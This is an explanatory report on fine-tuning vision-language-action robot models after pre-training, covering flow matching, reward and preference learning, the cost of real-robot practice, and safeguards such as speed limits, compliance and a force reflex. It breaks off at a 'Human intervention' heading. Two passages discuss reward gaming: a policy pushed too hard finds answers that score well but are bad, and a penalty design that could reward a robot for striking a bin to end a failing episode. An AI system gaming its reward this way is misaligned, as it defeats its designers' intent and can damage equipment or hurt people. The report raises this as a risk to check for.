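# Fine-tuning robot foundation models after pre-training: rewards, preferences, and the cost and danger of real-world trials

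## Robot foundation models and what pre-training leaves unfinished

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into motion. Developers first train it on recordings of many tasks, often from many kinds of robot. This stage is called pre-training, and all later work to adapt the model to a particular job is called post-training. The language models behind chatbots go through the same two stages. Much of their usefulness comes from post-training, in which people or automatic checks judge the model's own answers and developers adjust the model towards the better ones. Roboticists now want to do the same for machines that fold laundry, pack boxes and make coffee, because their pre-trained models can do many tasks most of the time but few reliably enough to work unattended. This is difficult because a robot's attempts happen in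 the physical world, where each one can take minutes and can break something.

### How a vision-language-action model works

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that requires images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands. The definition excludes programs in which a language model only picks a ready-made skill, such as "open the drawer", from a menu. The paper traces the standard design to RT-2. Google built RT-2 by taking a vision-language model, a network that had already learned from internet data to connect pictures with text, and training it further to output robot actions.

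*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example from the company Physical Intelligence. π0's backbone, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, takes in two or three camera images and the instruction. The action expert, which has 300 million parameters, takes in the robot's joint angles, draws on the backbone's internal activity, and produces the motion. This division saves time because the backbone processes the images only once for each decision, while the smaller action expert runs several times.

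The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted all at once. In π0 a chunk holds 50 actions, which last one second at the top control rate of 50 per second. Each action is a list of 18 numbers, so a chunk has 900. The 18 numbers are enough for two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that goes up and down, with zeros for whatever a simpler robot lacks. The robot carries out the chunk, or the part of it that its programmers choose to use, without observing the scene again.

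Two years later, models follow the same design with larger components. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) joins a 4-billion-parameter backbone to a 1.15-billion-parameter action expert. It precedes each instruction with a line of text naming the robot, its arms and its control rate, so that one network can control different robots.

### Flow matching, step by step

The action expert has to turn a scene into 900 suitable numbers, and the obvious ways of doing so have drawbacks. One way is to divide each dimension of movement into 256 bins and treat the bins as words, which lets a language model predict actions exactly as it predicts text. Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2026) point out in *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* that this causes rounding errors and allows only three to five predictions a second, which is too slow for fine work. Another way is to predict a single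 best value for each number. But if half the human operators went round an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the two paths, which leads straight into the obstacle.

Flow matching avoids both problems by generating an action out of random noise. Training repeats four steps, which Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, give in general form and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *πRL*, write out for robots:

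1. Take an observation *o* from the recordings, together with the chunk *A* that the human operator carried out there.
2. Draw a chunk of pure random noise, ε, of the same size.
3. Pick a number τ between 0 and 1 and mix the two: $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$. At τ = 0 the mixture is all noise, at τ = 1 all action.
4. Give the network the mixture, τ and the observation, and train it to output the direction from the noise to the action, $A - \varepsilon$. The loss is the squared error, $\| v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \|^2$.

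Many different pairs of noise and action pass through the same mixed point, so the network can only learn the average direction there. Lipman and colleagues prove that noise samples following these average directions from τ = 0 to τ = 1 end up distributed like the data, so some go left of the obstacle and others go right.

To act, the robot's computer sets the 900 numbers to fresh noise, then repeatedly uses the network to compute a direction and moves the numbers a small step along it: $A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o)$. π0 takes ten steps, with $\delta = 0.1$.

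### What copying cannot teach

All of this is imitation learning. Usually, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and movements, and the network learns to predict the movements from the images. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains this process for a general reader. Further training of this kind on a particular task is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It works well enough that *OGPO* (2026) still describes it as a dominant way to adapt VLAs, but it has three weaknesses.

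Errors can compound when a policy (the trained model, which chooses actions from observations) imitates demonstrations. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations that the demonstrator visited, and the task has *T* steps. One error can carry the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it may err at every remaining step. There are *T* chances of a first error, and each can lead to up to *T* mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can reach *T*²ε, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If ε is one in 10,000, the bound is one mistake over 100 steps but 100 mistakes over 1,000. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and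 retrains. If the expert can recover from the learner's errors, mistakes then grow only in proportion to *T*.

In continuous motion, a robot's error can in the worst case grow exponentially with the length of the task, whereas in discrete settings such as language it grows polynomially or not at all. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proof of this. It then shows that action chunks prevent the exponential growth if the robot is stable by itself, for instance because a low-level controller holds the arm to its commanded position. If the robot is not stable, small random disturbances during the demonstrations help, because they make the expert show how to recover. Black and colleagues get recoveries with less effort from the untidy part of their pre-training data, in which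 operators make mistakes and correct them. Present VLAs thus already have some of these protections, so the exponential result is better read as a warning about careless designs than as a forecast for π0.

The second weakness is that imitation limits a policy's speed and skill. Remote control is clumsy, and Potter notes that operators often can't feel what the robot touches. A policy that copies them also copies their pace and hesitations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) state in *π*0.6* that an imitating policy is at best as good as its demonstrations. Black and colleagues choose only the most fluent demonstrations for their final training stage, which raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

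Third, the data contains no information about how serious a failure is. The loss measures distance from the operator's action, so a three-millimetre error counts the same in open air as at the rim of a full glass. *Q-VGM* (2026) points out that SFT also gets no learning signal from the robot's own failed and half-successful attempts, which any working policy produces in abundance.

Stanford CS 224R's *RL for Robot Foundation Models*, a 2026 lecture, reports that success usually plateaus at around 80%, while autonomous work often needs 99% or more. Going from 80% to 99% reduces failures by a factor of twenty. A robot that does thirty jobs an hour would need help about once every three hours instead of six times an hour.

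The 80% figure is a rule of thumb that the lecture illustrates with only one model, tested in rooms it had not been trained on, but newer results are close to it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports on a model pre-trained on 100,000 hours of data. The model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four new tasks after an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task, and in 85% after an average of under 40 hours. On one of the four, refilling a printer, success fell from 70% to 60% with the extra demonstrations. (The per-task figures are all multiples of ten, which suggests very few trials per task, so the fall may be chance.) *Qwen-VLA* reaches 97.9% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, and 76.9% on physical two-armed robots under unfamiliar conditions. More and better demonstrations clearly help, but gaining the last fifteen or twenty points this way looks slow, and demonstrations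 can't teach a robot to work faster than the people who recorded them, however many there are.

### The recipe from language models

Language models had a related problem, since learning to continue web pages does not by itself make a network do what its user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method OpenAI used to address this in its InstructGPT models.

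The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers on some 13,000 prompts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this closely resembles copying demonstrations in robotics.

In the second step, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and trained a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores therefore determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other.

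The third step is reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. As Ouyang and colleagues mention, the method was first developed on simple simulated robots and Atari games, and only later applied to language.

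Robotics has borrowed the term "post-training" along with the recipe, but papers apply it to different parts of that recipe. Xiaomi Robotics (July 2026) uses it for further supervised training, on real-robot recordings that fit the model to actual machines and on labelled examples that teach it to follow plain instructions. Black and colleagues used it the same way. In *Qwen-VLA*, the stages after pre-training include both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. In this report, post-training means everything after pre-training, but the discussion mainly concerns learning from outcomes and judgements, in the form of rewards, preferences and corrections.

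The third step has a safeguard. A reward model is itself only an imitation of human judgement, and if the training pushes hard enough it will find answers that score well and are bad. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the SFT model. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) gives the objective in what is now its common form, here as a quantity to maximise:

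$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big(r(x,y)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

π is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ in the probabilities they give to answers. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Amin and colleagues write nearly the same objective for robots, but they replace the single score $r(x,y)$ with a sum of rewards over a whole episode. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start until success, failure or the time limit.

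A *reward* is a number that scores a moment or an outcome, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode. The *value* of a situation is the return expected from there on if the policy continues as usual. The *advantage* of an action is how much it raises or lowers the expected return relative to that value. If a finished task earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the value is the chance of success. Suppose a robot reaching for a cup has a value of 0.8, and a crooked grasp lowers it to 0.5. The advantage of that grasp is −0.3. A network called a critic can learn to estimate value, and its estimates are enough to pick out the bad grasp without anyone labeling it, even if the episode went wrong only a minute later.

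Methods also differ in whose attempts they can learn from. An *on-policy* method needs attempts by the current version of the policy and discards them once the policy changes. An *off-policy* method can also use attempts by older versions, other policies or human operators. PPO is on-policy, which is tolerable when new samples are easy to collect.

The objective with its penalty has a neat solution, which Amin and colleagues quote as well known:

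$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\, \exp\!\big(A(o,a)/\beta\big)$$

(*A* is now the advantage of action *a* under the reference policy.) The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted, so that actions with a higher advantage become more likely relative to the others. The smaller β is, the larger the change. The starting model matters so much because, under this formula, an action to which it gives zero probability stays at zero, however good the action would have been.

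### The missing probability

Both the formula and the algorithms speak of the probability of an action. The classic update in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, A(o_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A language model already computes a probability for every token it emits, so $\log \pi$ is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that VLAs with binned actions can compute it the same way, and that VLAs that predict a bell curve for each action also give a probability. A flow-matching VLA outputs an action without its probability.

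Papers on robots often call the probability "intractable", which is puzzling at first, since Lipman and colleagues list exact likelihoods among the benefits of flow models. Their formula, in the notation used above, is

$$\log p(A \mid o) = \log p_0(\varepsilon) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} v_\theta(A^\tau, o)\, d\tau$$

where $A^\tau$ is now the path that the flow takes from the noise ε to the action *A*. The first term, the density of the starting noise, is trivial. The second keeps account of how the flow squeezes or spreads neighbouring points on the way: where it crowds them together, the density of actions rises. The trouble is the divergence, div, which is the sum of the diagonal of a table of derivatives. For a chunk of 900 numbers the table has 900 rows and 900 columns, and the calculation needs that diagonal at every point of the path. A random-probe estimate replaces it with one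 backward pass through the network per step, at the price of noise. And the integral is only as good as the path, which ten coarse steps trace roughly; Chen and colleagues object that the likelihood is inaccurate with so few. So the probability exists, but it is too expensive and too rough to compute afresh at every update. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies with Density Transport* (2026) says "very expensive", which is nearer the mark than "intractable".

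Chen and colleagues add that generation is deterministic once the noise is drawn, which leaves the usual algorithms no randomness to explore with along the way. (A new draw of noise does still give a new action, and some methods make use of that.)

Ways to avoid computing the exact probability of an action chunk have drawbacks. One is to skip the probability and backpropagate the critic's score through all the generating steps, but in the experiments of *Q-VGM* this made the gradients explode and the training collapse. Another is to approximate it. *CrossVLA* (2026) needs a probability for DPO, a method of learning from preferences, and uses the flow-matching loss as a stand-in. If the network predicts the directions towards a chunk with little error, the chunk counts as likely. This takes little compute because it tests only four values of τ, but the loss gives only a bound on the true likelihood,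 and *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies with Density Transport* warns that optimising such bounds biases the gradient. Much of the variety among methods for robots comes from how they handle the difficulty of computing this probability.

Mathematical methods may get around the missing probability, but they can do less about the trials. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, an episode is one prompt, one answer and one score. The complex tasks that Black and colleagues set π0 take between 5 and 20 minutes. At one action chunk a second, that is 300 to 1,200 chunks, each of which changes what the cameras show next.

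| | Language-model answer | Robot episode |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sample | Seconds or minutes, with thousands in parallel | 5 to 20 minutes for the complex tasks of Black and colleagues; one at a time on each robot |
| Repeatability from the same start | Exact: the same prompt goes in again, and the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues ranked 4 to 9 answers to it | Approximate: someone has to put the objects back, and a crumpled shirt never lies the same way twice |
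| Who can score it | Anyone who can read and judge the text, at any time, or a reward model | Someone who watches the robot or its video, a sensor, or a learned judge |
| Reversibility | Complete during training: delete the text | Partial: spills, broken parts and injuries remain |

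## What practice on a real robot costs

When a physical robot practices a task, someone judges whether each attempt succeeded, puts the objects back for the next one and often watches throughout, ready to take over. A graphics processor (GPU) computes the actions while the robot moves, and more GPUs later retrain the network on the results. Robots also break down occasionally. Papers differ in which of these things they count, so the same headline figure can represent very different amounts of work.

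### Where the time goes

Each attempt on a real robot takes as long as the task itself, which is 5 to 15 minutes for the boxes, laundry and espresso of Amin and colleagues. A simulator can run faster than real time, and in thousands of copies at once. A physical robot can at most move its arms faster, up to the limits of its motors, but this does not make cloth fall, liquid flow or cardboard bend proportionally faster. A shirt swung twice as fast lands in a different place, so speeding up the arm changes the task that the robot practises.

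Each attempt must be followed by a success label and a reset. In the work of Amin and colleagues, people do both, and in some episodes they also watch the robot and correct it by remote control. *ALOE* (2026), another method for post-training VLAs, also depends on human supervision during practice and leaves automated resets for future work.

Computing the actions (inference) costs less, but the cost continues for as long as the robot runs. Amin and colleagues measured 100 to 150 milliseconds per decision on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that carries out, for example, 20 of the 50 actions in a chunk before it plans again, which is 0.4 seconds of movement. At that pace one H100 could serve about three robots, unless it handled several requests together, so a large fleet would need many GPUs. The company X Square Robot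 already operates hundreds of VLA-driven robots, and *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) describes the system it built to run their models on fewer GPUs. Its effective robot capacity is 1.26 to 3.75 times that of the best earlier systems.

Papers rarely report breakdowns, but *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives figures for a run with 96 two-armed robots. A fault occurred every 22 minutes on average across the fleet, or about once every 35 hours per robot. Faults took up 1.3% of all robot time, a little under half an hour each. One robot, for instance, lost the link to a motion sensor in its base and was collecting data again 13 minutes later.

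Because a robot's starts never repeat exactly, some training methods for language models are hard to carry over. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, does without a critic. It samples several answers to one prompt and takes the advantage of each answer to be its reward minus the group's average, $r_i - \bar r$. This works because every answer started from the same prompt. Suppose instead that attempt $i$ starts from its own situation $s_i$, with value $V(s_i)$, and that its actions add $A_i$ to the expected return. Apart from chance, the subtraction then gives

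$$r_i - \bar r = (A_i - \bar A) + \big(V(s_i) - \bar V\big)$$

The second bracket represents luck in the starting conditions. A robot that happened to be given a flat shirt would look skilful, and training would reinforce whatever it did.

Careful resets can shrink that term, but they take time. A single comparison of eight attempts at a ten-minute task, all from nearly the same start, takes 80 minutes of robot time plus eight resets. The trials still differ, because friction, contact and the robot's own behaviour vary between trials and between machines. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in *ENPIRE*, where three AI coding agents wrote programs to push a T-shaped block into position. All three agents succeeded in simulation, but two failed on the physical robot. PPO doesn't need identical starts, but it needs a great many attempts. According to Stanford CS 224R, PPO's results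 with VLAs so far come only from simulators.

### A budget for one round of box assembly

Amin and colleagues report enough about their box task for a rough budget. The robot picks up a flat sheet of cardboard, folds it into a box, labels the box and places it in a crate, all within 600 seconds. Each round of practice used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 attempts in which a person could step in, so the attempts lasted at most

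$$(600 + 360) \times 600 \text{ s} = 576{,}000 \text{ s} = 160 \text{ hours}$$

The true figure is lower because successful attempts end early. It may not be much lower for the failures, since most of them ran out of time. One robot running eight hours a day would take four working weeks to reach 160 hours, and a one-minute reset per attempt would add another 16 hours. Retraining took an average of about 200 H100-hours per round across the tasks, ranging from 20 to 520. Eight H100s would finish an average round in about a day.

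The paper gives no prices, so the figures here come from other sources. An advertisement on OpenTrain offered $30 to $55 an hour for people to operate robots on site in the United States. *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, from SVRC, a company that sells ready-made remote-control rigs, puts wages for on-site operators in American cities at $20 to $50 an hour and adds 30 to 40% for benefits, payroll tax and similar costs. SVRC's *Why Cost Tracking Matters* spreads the $50,000 price of a Franka arm, a common research model, over three years, which comes to $45 a day. SVRC's figures are one vendor's, and Amin and colleagues used different arms, so the table is reliable only for orders of magnitude.

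| Item, for one round of box assembly | Quantity | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operator per robot during the attempts | At most 160 hours | $4,200 to $11,200 |
| The same operator during resets, at an assumed minute each | 16 hours | $400 to $1,100 |
| Two arms at $45 a day each | Four weeks | $2,500 |
| Retraining, at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour | 200 H100-hours | $600 |

The operator costs more than the robot and the computing together. Cheaper arms widen the gap. SVRC's *Cost of Building a Teleoperation Rig* (2026) prices the parts for a complete two-armed rig at $20,000 to $25,000, plus 40 to 80 hours of an engineer's time. SVRC estimates that a safety cage or light curtain, which many places require by law around larger arms, adds $1,000 to $8,000. The budget would change substantially if one person could look after several robots. If one operator could reset and label four robots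 at once, the 100 hours of autonomous attempts would take 25 hours of that person's time. The 60 hours of supervised attempts would still take 60 hours, because someone who is ready to take over has to watch one robot closely.

A round of practice also isn't guaranteed to improve both reliability and speed. In box assembly, the first round raised the success rate but lowered the number of boxes finished per hour, and only the second round made the robot much faster. Folding T-shirts took much less work, with 300 attempts per round on four robots and no corrections, and the first round already raised the success rate above 90%.

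### Minutes of data and hours of work

Some recent papers report much shorter practice times. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to push an Ethernet plug into its socket, and after 5 minutes of data on that movement, their method outperformed the variants they compared it with. Those 5 minutes of data took about 40 minutes of experiment time.

The paper doesn't itemize the other 35 minutes, but dividing them by the number of attempts gives a rough estimate. The decisive phase of such a task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, so 5 minutes of data hold between 15 and 60 attempts. That leaves about 35 to 140 seconds per attempt for resets and everything else, seven times as long as the attempt itself. Resets add proportionally more time to short tasks. A one-minute reset adds 10% to a ten-minute box task, but it makes a ten-second plug attempt take 70 seconds.

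Over a whole experiment, Xu and colleagues ran 400 to 1,000 episodes per task and collected 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, excluding resets and other overhead. Operators had first recorded 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task. Operators may spend even longer at the controls because, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of remote-control recordings are useful for training. During practice, a person also labelled each outcome, decided when the learning policy should take over from the original one, and sometimes made corrections.

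*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 19.1 minutes of online data over eight tasks, after which the robot succeeded in 30 of 30 test trials on each. That average is the time the robot spent moving. The robot takes ten steps a second, so 10,000 steps last just under 17 minutes, and the paper lists 18 minutes for each of the three tasks with that many steps. The remaining minute is too short to include the resets or the pauses for training.

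Practice also takes considerable human work. Dong and colleagues collected 10 to 40 demonstrations per task and, where the model was too weak at first, trained it by imitation until it succeeded about 40% of the time. They wrote a separate success detector for every task, such as one for scooping sweets that counts pixels of the right colour above the target bowl. People reset the scene between episodes in three of the eight tasks, and in others whenever an egg left the pan or too many sweets landed on the table. An operator stood by to correct the robot, mostly in the early stages. When the researchers removed the corrections on two tasks, the robot still succeeded 30 times out of 30 but needed substantially more practice, so operator time and robot time can partly substitute for each other.

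Similarly, robots said to improve without experts may have relied on experts earlier. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, average success over five tasks was 36.3% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and expert corrections on many robots raised it to 81.0%. The robots then learned from their own attempts, with people only labelling and resetting, and reached 97.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the stage that needed no experts.

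Data time is still a sensible measure for comparing algorithms, since it doesn't depend on how quickly a laboratory resets its workspace. Elapsed time and staffing matter more to someone planning a project, but few papers report either.

### The price of a mistake

Training runs go wrong, and the consequences depend on when the policy learns. In online reinforcement learning, the policy changes while it gathers episodes. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed set of recordings, and the iterated version alternates between recording and retraining. In an example from Stanford CS 224R, an online method may update the network once after every time step, whereas an iterated offline method might collect 1,000 episodes and then update the network 10,000 times.

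Suppose an engineer sets the learning rate, which governs the size of each adjustment, ten times too high. If training is offline, the recordings are unharmed, so the engineer can correct the setting and train again. Going by the average from Amin and colleagues, that takes 200 GPU-hours and no robot time. If training is online, the damaged policy was choosing the actions, so the new episodes mostly record how it behaves. The engineer has to run the experiment again, which requires more resets and staff time. The lecture gives this as a strong reason to prefer offline training for large models, whose settings take many runs to get right.

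The advantage is limited. Online methods tend to need less data, and repeating 40 minutes of practice with an Ethernet plug is much less of a burden than repeating 160 hours of box assembly. The iterated version also doesn't fully protect against mistakes, because the policy from one round collects the data for the next. An error found after the second round has already affected half of the recordings. Online training looks practical for short tasks with quick resets but risky for long ones.

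### Making resets cheaper

The simplest way to reduce practice time on the robot is to practise only the hard part. Xu and colleagues' tasks lasted 30 to 120 seconds, but the original model usually managed the grasping and carrying well enough, so the learning policy took over only for the final 5 to 20 seconds. In the first stage of training, the robot began each episode already holding, for example, both ends of the zip tie. These starts were neater than those the robot later created for itself, so for the two hardest tasks the researchers added a second stage in which the robot performed the whole task. Success was lower in these full runs because errors from the earlier steps carried over.

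Xiao and colleagues combine this shortcut with automatic resets. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, build a reset routine from ready-made tools. For a computer part that the robot must seat in a socket, the routine finds the part and the socket in the camera image and grips the part, checking the motor force for signs of slipping. It then pulls the part out and carries it along a collision-free path to the starting position. If a step fails, the routine tries again. In several tasks, the routine resets straight to the start of the hardest phase. People give feedback while the agents build the routine and the success check, and after that the robot practises by itself. People do this work once per task, so it is worthwhile only if the robot practises that task for long enough.

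Not every mess yields to such a routine. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, point out that recovering objects from whatever state a failure leaves them in can be harder than the original task, so a robot that could reset any scene would already have much of the skill it is supposed to acquire. Their system, FIND, leaves the scene alone and looks for something else to practise in it. The robot works at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug stand. It has eight tasks in four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer. Each cycle has four steps:

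1. A vision-language model looks at the table and works out which of the eight tasks are possible at the moment.
2. The system draws one of these at random, with a weight of $\max(\epsilon, 1 - \hat p)$ for each, where $\hat p$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at that task and ε is a small number that keeps mastered tasks in occasional use.
3. The robot attempts the task.
4. The vision-language model compares pictures from before and after and decides whether the attempt succeeded. The verdict is the reward for training and also updates $\hat p$.

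If two tasks are possible, one with a 90% success rate and one with 40%, their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so the robot practises the weaker one six times out of seven. The judging model, GPT-5.6 Terra, picked a feasible task in 96 of 100 test scenes and judged all 100 picture pairs correctly. The two decisions together take about seven seconds.

In a representative run the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, one every 47 seconds. People had to rescue the scene 30 times, mostly because an object had fallen into an awkward position, and the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Average success over the eight tasks, across five runs, rose from 55% to 71.9%. (People judged 160 further attempts at every checkpoint of every run to measure this.)

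Thirty rescues are far fewer than 456 resets, but that is still one every 12 minutes, so somebody has to stay nearby. The reduction saves money only if that person has other robots to tend or other work to do. The final policy also fails in more than a quarter of attempts, after a start that included 50 demonstrations per task. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, the method also needs tasks that lead back to one another, such as opening and closing a drawer. Making espresso doesn't qualify because it can't be reversed.

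### More robots

Practice takes less time with several robots, though how much less depends on what the robots share. In *SOP* (2026), several robots feed their experience to one policy, and the time to reach 80% success fell roughly in proportion as the number of robots rose from one to two to four. Xiao and colleagues gave each robot its own coding agent, which tested its own ideas and borrowed from the others. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the T-shaped block from about five hours to two. Total robot time more than tripled, from 5 robot-hours to 16, because the agents spent more time reading each other's work while their robots stood idle. The agents also used more language-model output per robot.

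The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* kept the time lost to faults at 1.3% by restarting only the affected robot, discarding its unfinished episode and letting the others carry on. If every fault restarted the whole fleet, doubling the number of robots would double the share of time lost, because there would be twice as many faults and each would stop twice as many robots. A fleet of 96 with one fault every 22 minutes could hardly work that way.

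On the longest task in that study, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot collected data for the same amount of time, so larger fleets also had more data. The comparison shows what a company can gain by adding robots over the same number of days, but not whether each robot-hour produced more improvement in a larger fleet. Operators still labelled every episode and reset every scene, and that work grows with the number of episodes, regardless of how many robots share them.

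## Preventing damage and injury during training

A robot that learns from rewards has to try actions that nobody demonstrated to find better ones, and nobody knows beforehand exactly what those actions will do. This hardly matters in a simulator, but *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an uncontrolled motion on hardware can damage the robot or make it hit its surroundings. A reset routine can't undo some of this damage, such as a shattered glass or a cracked gearbox.

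### What can be harmed, and when

Training can damage the robot. Humanoid, a London company, trains its robots around the clock on factory tasks. Its June 2026 account, *KinetIQ Ascend*, describes collisions and large forces as routine. The robots handle heavy objects, and exploration adds movements that can break the robots.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists five hazards for a robot in a home. The robot can knock over fragile things while reaching for something next to them, tip a knife that lies half over the edge of a table, or touch a lit stove. It can also hit something that has just left the camera's view, or get stuck in a corner and repeatedly bump the walls.

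Engineers can usually keep people away from a robot while it trains, but not always. One of Humanoid's tasks ends with the robot handing an item to a person. A steel arm easily withstands forces that can injure a person's hand, so a setting that protects the robot may not protect the person.

Risk during training also differs from risk in deployment. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) treats safe exploration and safe execution as separate problems. During training, the policy tries random variations and changes from hour to hour, but there are few robots and somebody is usually watching. In deployment, the policy is steadier but runs for far longer with less supervision. Suppose a severe accident happens once in 10,000 attempts. A training run of 1,000 attempts then has about a 10% chance of one. A hundred deployed robots, each making thirty attempts an hour, would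 average one every three or four hours.

A measure that makes training safer doesn't necessarily make the finished policy safer. Training in a simulator avoids real accidents during training, but the policy it produces may still be unsafe. An operator who protects the robot during training won't be there afterwards. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) accounts for this in its test procedure. The operator may rescue the robot during training, but during testing may only press the emergency stop, and every drop or departure from the workspace counts as a failure.

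### Workspace and speed limits

The simplest safeguard is a boundary around the work area. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the software ends the episode if the robot's hand stays outside the boundary for several steps in a row. Because the hand can keep moving during those steps, the boundary has to lie well short of where damage begins. The software also scales down the commanded movements before they reach the motors.

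Speed limits matter because the energy of a moving arm, $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy. New Chinese standards recommend that a humanoid robot move at no more than 0.5 metres per second near people, about half strolling pace, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Reward training encourages higher speeds whenever faster work earns more reward. Robots from the company Humanoid end up working at 1.5 times the speed of the demonstrations, which means 2.25 times the energy. The limit therefore has to be set in the controller, where training can't change it.

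Humanoid's robots follow each prediction for 200 milliseconds before replanning, so even at a slow 0.5 metres per second, a hand travels 10 centimetres between decisions. If it hits something on the way, the policy can't respond until its next decision, so a faster system has to react.

### Compliance and the force reflex

Compliant control makes a robot yield when it touches something. In its simplest form, the controller treats the arm as a spring stretched between where it is and where the policy wants it:

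$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x)$$

If the policy aims 3 centimetres below a table top and the stiffness *K* is 1,000 newtons per metre, the hand presses on the table with 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-kilogram bag. With ten times the stiffness, the same mistake would produce 300 newtons.

VLAs need help limiting contact force, because a policy that learned from images and positions may have no sense of force. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) tested several VLAs on eight simulated contact tasks and counted an attempt as a success only if the contact force stayed under 30 newtons. None succeeded in more than 54% of attempts on any task, and on some tasks they always failed. The paper's method uses a vision-language model to choose the robot's stiffness for each situation, then adjusts it based on measured forces. This reduced excessive force on seven of the eight tasks.

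Humanoid also relies on compliance first, but reports that the arm can yield only while its joints have room to move. Once a joint reaches its limit, the force goes straight into the structure. A stiffer arm deviates less from its intended motion, so it reaches its end stops less often, but it also absorbs less of each impact. Humanoid found that tuning the stiffness for each task protected only against the collisions its engineers had anticipated.

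The company therefore added a reflex that works independently of the compliance. It has four steps:

1. A sensor measures the force and twist at the wrist.
2. If the force crosses a threshold, the controller halts the arm.
3. The controller replays the most recent commands in reverse, which quickly pulls the hand back the way it came. The hand has just passed along that path, so it is probably clear.
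4. The episode ends.

The last step, ending the episode, also trains the policy. Humanoid gives a reward for success, so an episode that ends early receives no further reward. If the robot had an 80% chance of success before it slammed into the bin, the action that triggered the stop has an advantage of −0.8, and training makes that action less likely. The reflex triggered less and less often over the training run. Imitation can't produce this effect, because a policy that copies demonstrations also copies any excessive force in them.

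Ending an episode punishes the robot only if continuing would have earned it a positive reward on average. Humanoid also deducts points for errors such as a missed grasp. Suppose success earns 1 point, a jumbled bin offers a 10% chance of success, and the expected deductions are 0.2 points. Continuing is then worth −0.1, so the robot would score higher by hitting the bin hard enough to end the episode. The falling number of stops suggests that this didn't happen at Humanoid, but anyone who adopts the design with heavier penalties should check for it.

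The reflex is also limited by its wrist sensor, which registers only forces on the hand or the object it holds, so an elbow that strikes a bystander won't trigger it. Because the reflex responds to contact, it acts only after a blow has begun. Humanoid presents both safeguards as protection for its hardware and gives no counts of injuries or breakages. The safeguards look sensible, but there is no published record of how well they work.

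### Human intervention

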